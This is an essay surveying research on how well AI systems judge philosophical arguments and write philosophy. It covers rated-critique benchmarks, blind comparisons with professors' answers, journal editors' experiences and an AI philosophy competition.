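AI systems now do original mathematics in bulk. *Those OpenAI Math Results* (Weinberg 2026) reports that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts containing 337 results on open problems, in fields from number theory and topology to mathematical logic. The company said the average result took about three hours of computing. It had already announced a breakthrough on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Nobody has a comparable list for philosophy, but researchers have measured how well AI systems judge arguments and how readers rate the systems' writing.

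### Judging arguments

Philosophers who disagree about utilitarianism can often agree that a particular objection to it is a good one. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, used this kind of agreement to test AI systems on questions that have no agreed answer. They collected arguments about ethics, decision theory, the philosophy of mind, AI safety and politics, along with 951 critiques of them, about half written by AI models. They rated each critique by hand from 0 to 1 on seven scales.

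The two most important scales are centrality, which is how badly the argument would suffer if the claims under attack were false, and strength, which is how far the critique refutes those claims. Multiplying them gives how far the critique refutes the whole argument. For example, a critique that fully refutes a claim the argument only half depends on gets a product of 0.5. The other scales cover whether the critique is correct, clear, and focused on one issue, how much of it is padding, and how good it is overall.

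One of the arguments is about whether anyone can derive a conclusion about what people ought to do from premises about how things are:

1. One of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One critique is that premise 1 already contains an "ought". Three people rated it, and none gave it more than 0.05 overall. Premise 1 only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and the report could be true even if Bertie had no such duty. Another critique is that premise 2 is at fault, because the argument works only if people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The same three people gave this critique between 0.95 and 1.

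Claude Opus 4, a model made by Anthropic, gave the first critique 0.9. It identified premise 1 as describing a belief, but still claimed that the premise contained a hidden "ought". This was one of its largest mistakes, and Cooper and colleagues consider it a fairly typical kind, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion after little reasoning.

The human ratings are also open to question. All three people gave the second critique full marks for strength, but a defender of the argument could reply that premise 2 isn't a moral claim, since it could be true of a woman whose only beliefs were about the weather. The test therefore measures agreement with a small group of raters, mainly Emery Cooper, who rated nearly all the critiques.

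To compare models, Cooper and colleagues took pairs of critiques of the same argument. A model loses nothing if it orders a pair as Cooper did, and loses the difference between her two scores if it reverses them. For example, a model would lose a full point for preferring the first critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument to the second, but only 0.02 for reversing two critiques that she scored at 0.45 and 0.43.

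| Model | Average loss |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.127 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.148 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 |

The margin of error is about 0.02 either way, so the top three are too close to separate. But newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, larger models did better than smaller ones, and the order resembled rankings on general tests. This fits the prediction that ability in science and philosophy will rise together, but only loosely, because Cooper and colleagues did not compare these scores with scores in science specifically. Some models may also have been judging style, since the long critiques that the researchers wrote were almost always strong and those written by AI were disproportionately weak.

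The best model was not far behind the human raters. On a different measure, the average distance between two sets of ratings, Caspar Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139, and GPT-5's differed by 0.208. These results are from 2025, however, and the model behind OpenAI's October mathematics is newer than any tested.

### Does training on checkable problems help?

Many models can spend extra time "thinking" before they answer, but this has not clearly made them better at judging philosophical arguments. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models with and without thinking. With it, the average loss (lower is better) fell in six pairs, rose in three and stayed the same in one, and the changes were generally small compared with the margin of error. Claude Opus 4.1's loss fell from 0.090 to 0.086, for instance, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112.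 Developers have trained models to think mainly on mathematics and programming, and Cooper and colleagues' best guess is that training on checkable answers does not generalise to questions like these.

This is weak evidence against the prediction that such training improves philosophical judgment. In six of the ten pairs, the researchers ran the same model with thinking switched on and off, so both versions had the same training. Even with thinking off, models wrote out an analysis before giving their scores. OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o3-pro also did clearly better than its non-reasoning models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, although the two groups may differ in other ways too.

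Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona (2025), in *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic*, asked whether models that reason well about mathematics can also follow arguments between scientists. In one of their seven tasks, models had to classify sentences from authors' replies to reviewers of computer science papers as accepting the reviewer's point, disputing it or doing neither. OpenAI's o3 was right 49.5% of the time, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 32.5%, which is no better than guessing. In another task, o3 was 99% accurate at classifying sentences as evidence for a claim, evidence against it or neither. But the right answer was "neither" 98% of the time, so a program that always answered "neither" would have done almost as well.

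Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona then trained a much smaller model on worked examples of scientific argument and rewarded it for correct answers that drew on the text. This model outperformed o3 at classifying authors' replies. They concluded that developers have to teach this kind of reasoning explicitly. The small model may instead have learned the conventions behind the labels. "Thank you, we will clarify this" could count as agreement or as politeness, and o3 had seen no examples showing which.

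If Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona are right, their result counts against the claim that AI systems have mastered the methods of science. A system that proves theorems but can't tell when a scientist is conceding a point has mastered only some of those methods. Naturalists could then explain its failures in philosophy and still hold that philosophy and science share a method.

### Noticing what matters

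Models do well at listing relevant considerations. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) revisits 1,000 moral dilemmas for which professional philosophers had written detailed guides to what a good analysis should cover. It reports that when leading models wrote their own guides, they included 83–89% of the considerations in the philosophers' guides. So models can probably identify both Anna's promise and the cyclist's injury as relevant. Deciding which matters more is harder, and moral philosophers disagree about such decisions.

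Law offers another way to grade a philosophical skill. For *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), three annotators trained in the philosophy of law answered fourteen questions about each of 220 American court opinions, and a model's answers can be graded against theirs. But a model could correctly identify every judge's theory of law without being able to tell which theory was true.

### Writing philosophy

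*Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (Meng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable evidence about AI writing, from a small study. It followed 16 philosophy scholars and students from 2023 to 2025, though a few dropped out. Each year, the participants proposed questions they thought would best distinguish a human from an AI system. Eleven philosophy professors answered one question each, and an OpenAI model answered all the questions. The participants then rated the answers out of five without knowing who or what had written them.

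| Year | Model | AI answers | Professors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

In 2025 the AI answers scored higher on all six criteria, including philosophical depth (4.1 against 3.7) and originality (3.8 against 3.6). Yet in interviews the participants denied more firmly than before that AI could really do philosophy. One said that AI always works within a given framework and never questions it. In the version published in 2026, which Weinberg (2026) quotes in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, the researchers say that the participants did not update their beliefs as the systems improved. Weinberg suspects some goalpost-moving, along with some real reflection on what philosophy is.

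GPT-4.5 was not necessarily a better philosopher than the professors. Nine of the 16 raters were students when the study began. The professors received 40 yuan a year, which gave them little reason to do their best work. The same eleven professors supplied the human answers every year, yet their average score rose by almost half a point, so the raters may have become more generous or the questions easier. Meng and colleagues were still analysing the data when they released the 2025 paper, so the small difference in originality could be due to chance.

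The rise in the AI scores is too large to dismiss on these grounds, and it suggests that any gap in answering single questions had become small by 2025. It is poor evidence about checkable training, because none of the three models was one of OpenAI's reasoning models. GPT-3, which is older than all three, could already write plausible philosophical prose. *From Text to Discovery* (2026) describes research in which it imitated the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Experts could tell the imitations from Dennett's own writing more often than chance, but less reliably than the researchers had expected.

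Journal editors have seen less impressive work from AI. Strohmaier writes that journals now receive significant numbers of AI-generated papers "of dubious quality", and that AI models tend to dwell on minor technical points. Commenting on *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (Daily Nous, 2026), the philosopher Daniel Greco said that the submissions he suspected were AI-written went on for pages saying very little or had other serious problems, and that he had not yet seen a good paper that looked AI-written.

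Greco's experience may be misleading, because a referee has no reason to suspect a good paper that doesn't read like AI. In a piece listed in *Mini-Heap* (Weinberg 2026), Amos Wollen argues that some philosophers have used AI in writing published articles without saying so. If so, some AI-assisted writing has satisfied referees, but that doesn't show that AI supplied the ideas.

The same uncertainty affects figures on how widely people use AI. Weinberg (2026) reports in *AI Use in STEM and Philosophy Dissertations* that Daniel Gross, Dror Shvadron and Hansen Zhang found AI writing in 29% of American science and engineering dissertations filed in 2026. They found it more often among students from non-English-speaking backgrounds, which suggests that many wanted help with their English rather than with their research.

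The AI Philosophy Competition, now under way, should give a better idea of what AI can write at its best. Entrants could submit up to three essays on any philosophical topic by 31 October 2026. AI had to do most of the writing, and entrants had to explain how they produced each essay. The judges include Greco, David Chalmers, Cian Dorr and Herman Cappelen. They will award $11,000 in prizes, including $5,000 for creative methods, and announce the results at the end of January 2027.

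The judges will see the essays that entrants thought worth submitting, so a strong winner would show what a model can do with some human guidance rather than what it usually produces. The reports on methods may be more informative than the ranking. If a philosopher chose the best essays from hundreds of drafts by a model, the philosopher would deserve much of the credit for judgment.

### Solving problems

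The gap between AI's performance in mathematics and in philosophy is widest in solving problems. OpenAI released 337 mathematical results at once, while Strohmaier knows of no well-documented case of AI solving a philosophical problem. The comparison is a little unfair, since philosophers seldom agree that a human has solved one either. Even if a system published the correct answer to whether time passes, philosophers would dispute it.

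The mathematical results also show that good writing matters little when others can check the work. It matters more in philosophy, where reading an argument is the main way to tell whether it works. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, whom Weinberg quotes on the October results, called the writing so horrible that people can't read it without help from AI, but thought there was a lot to learn from it. In Meng's study, by contrast, the AI answers got their highest marks for coherence and clarity and their lowest for originality.

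Part of the gap may exist because, as Strohmaier points out, philosophers have rarely used the methods behind recent discoveries in mathematics, though these are available to them. He expects results to improve as people spend more on computing. For disputes that have no definite answer, he hopes AI systems will at least work out which positions people could hold consistently after considering all the objections.

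*Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay 2026) describes Pensatura, a prototype built by Clay and Caleb Ontiveros. It assigns AI systems different parts of the work on a question, such as finding sources, developing arguments and raising objections. It records each argument's premises and, separately, how they support the conclusion, so that later work can challenge either. For now it covers only philosophical questions about AI research.

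Pensatura can also translate some arguments into Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. The check would catch an invalid argument, but it would not have helped Claude Opus 4 with Aunt Dahlia's argument, which is valid. Lean would accept it without checking whether premise 2 is really a claim about what people ought to do.
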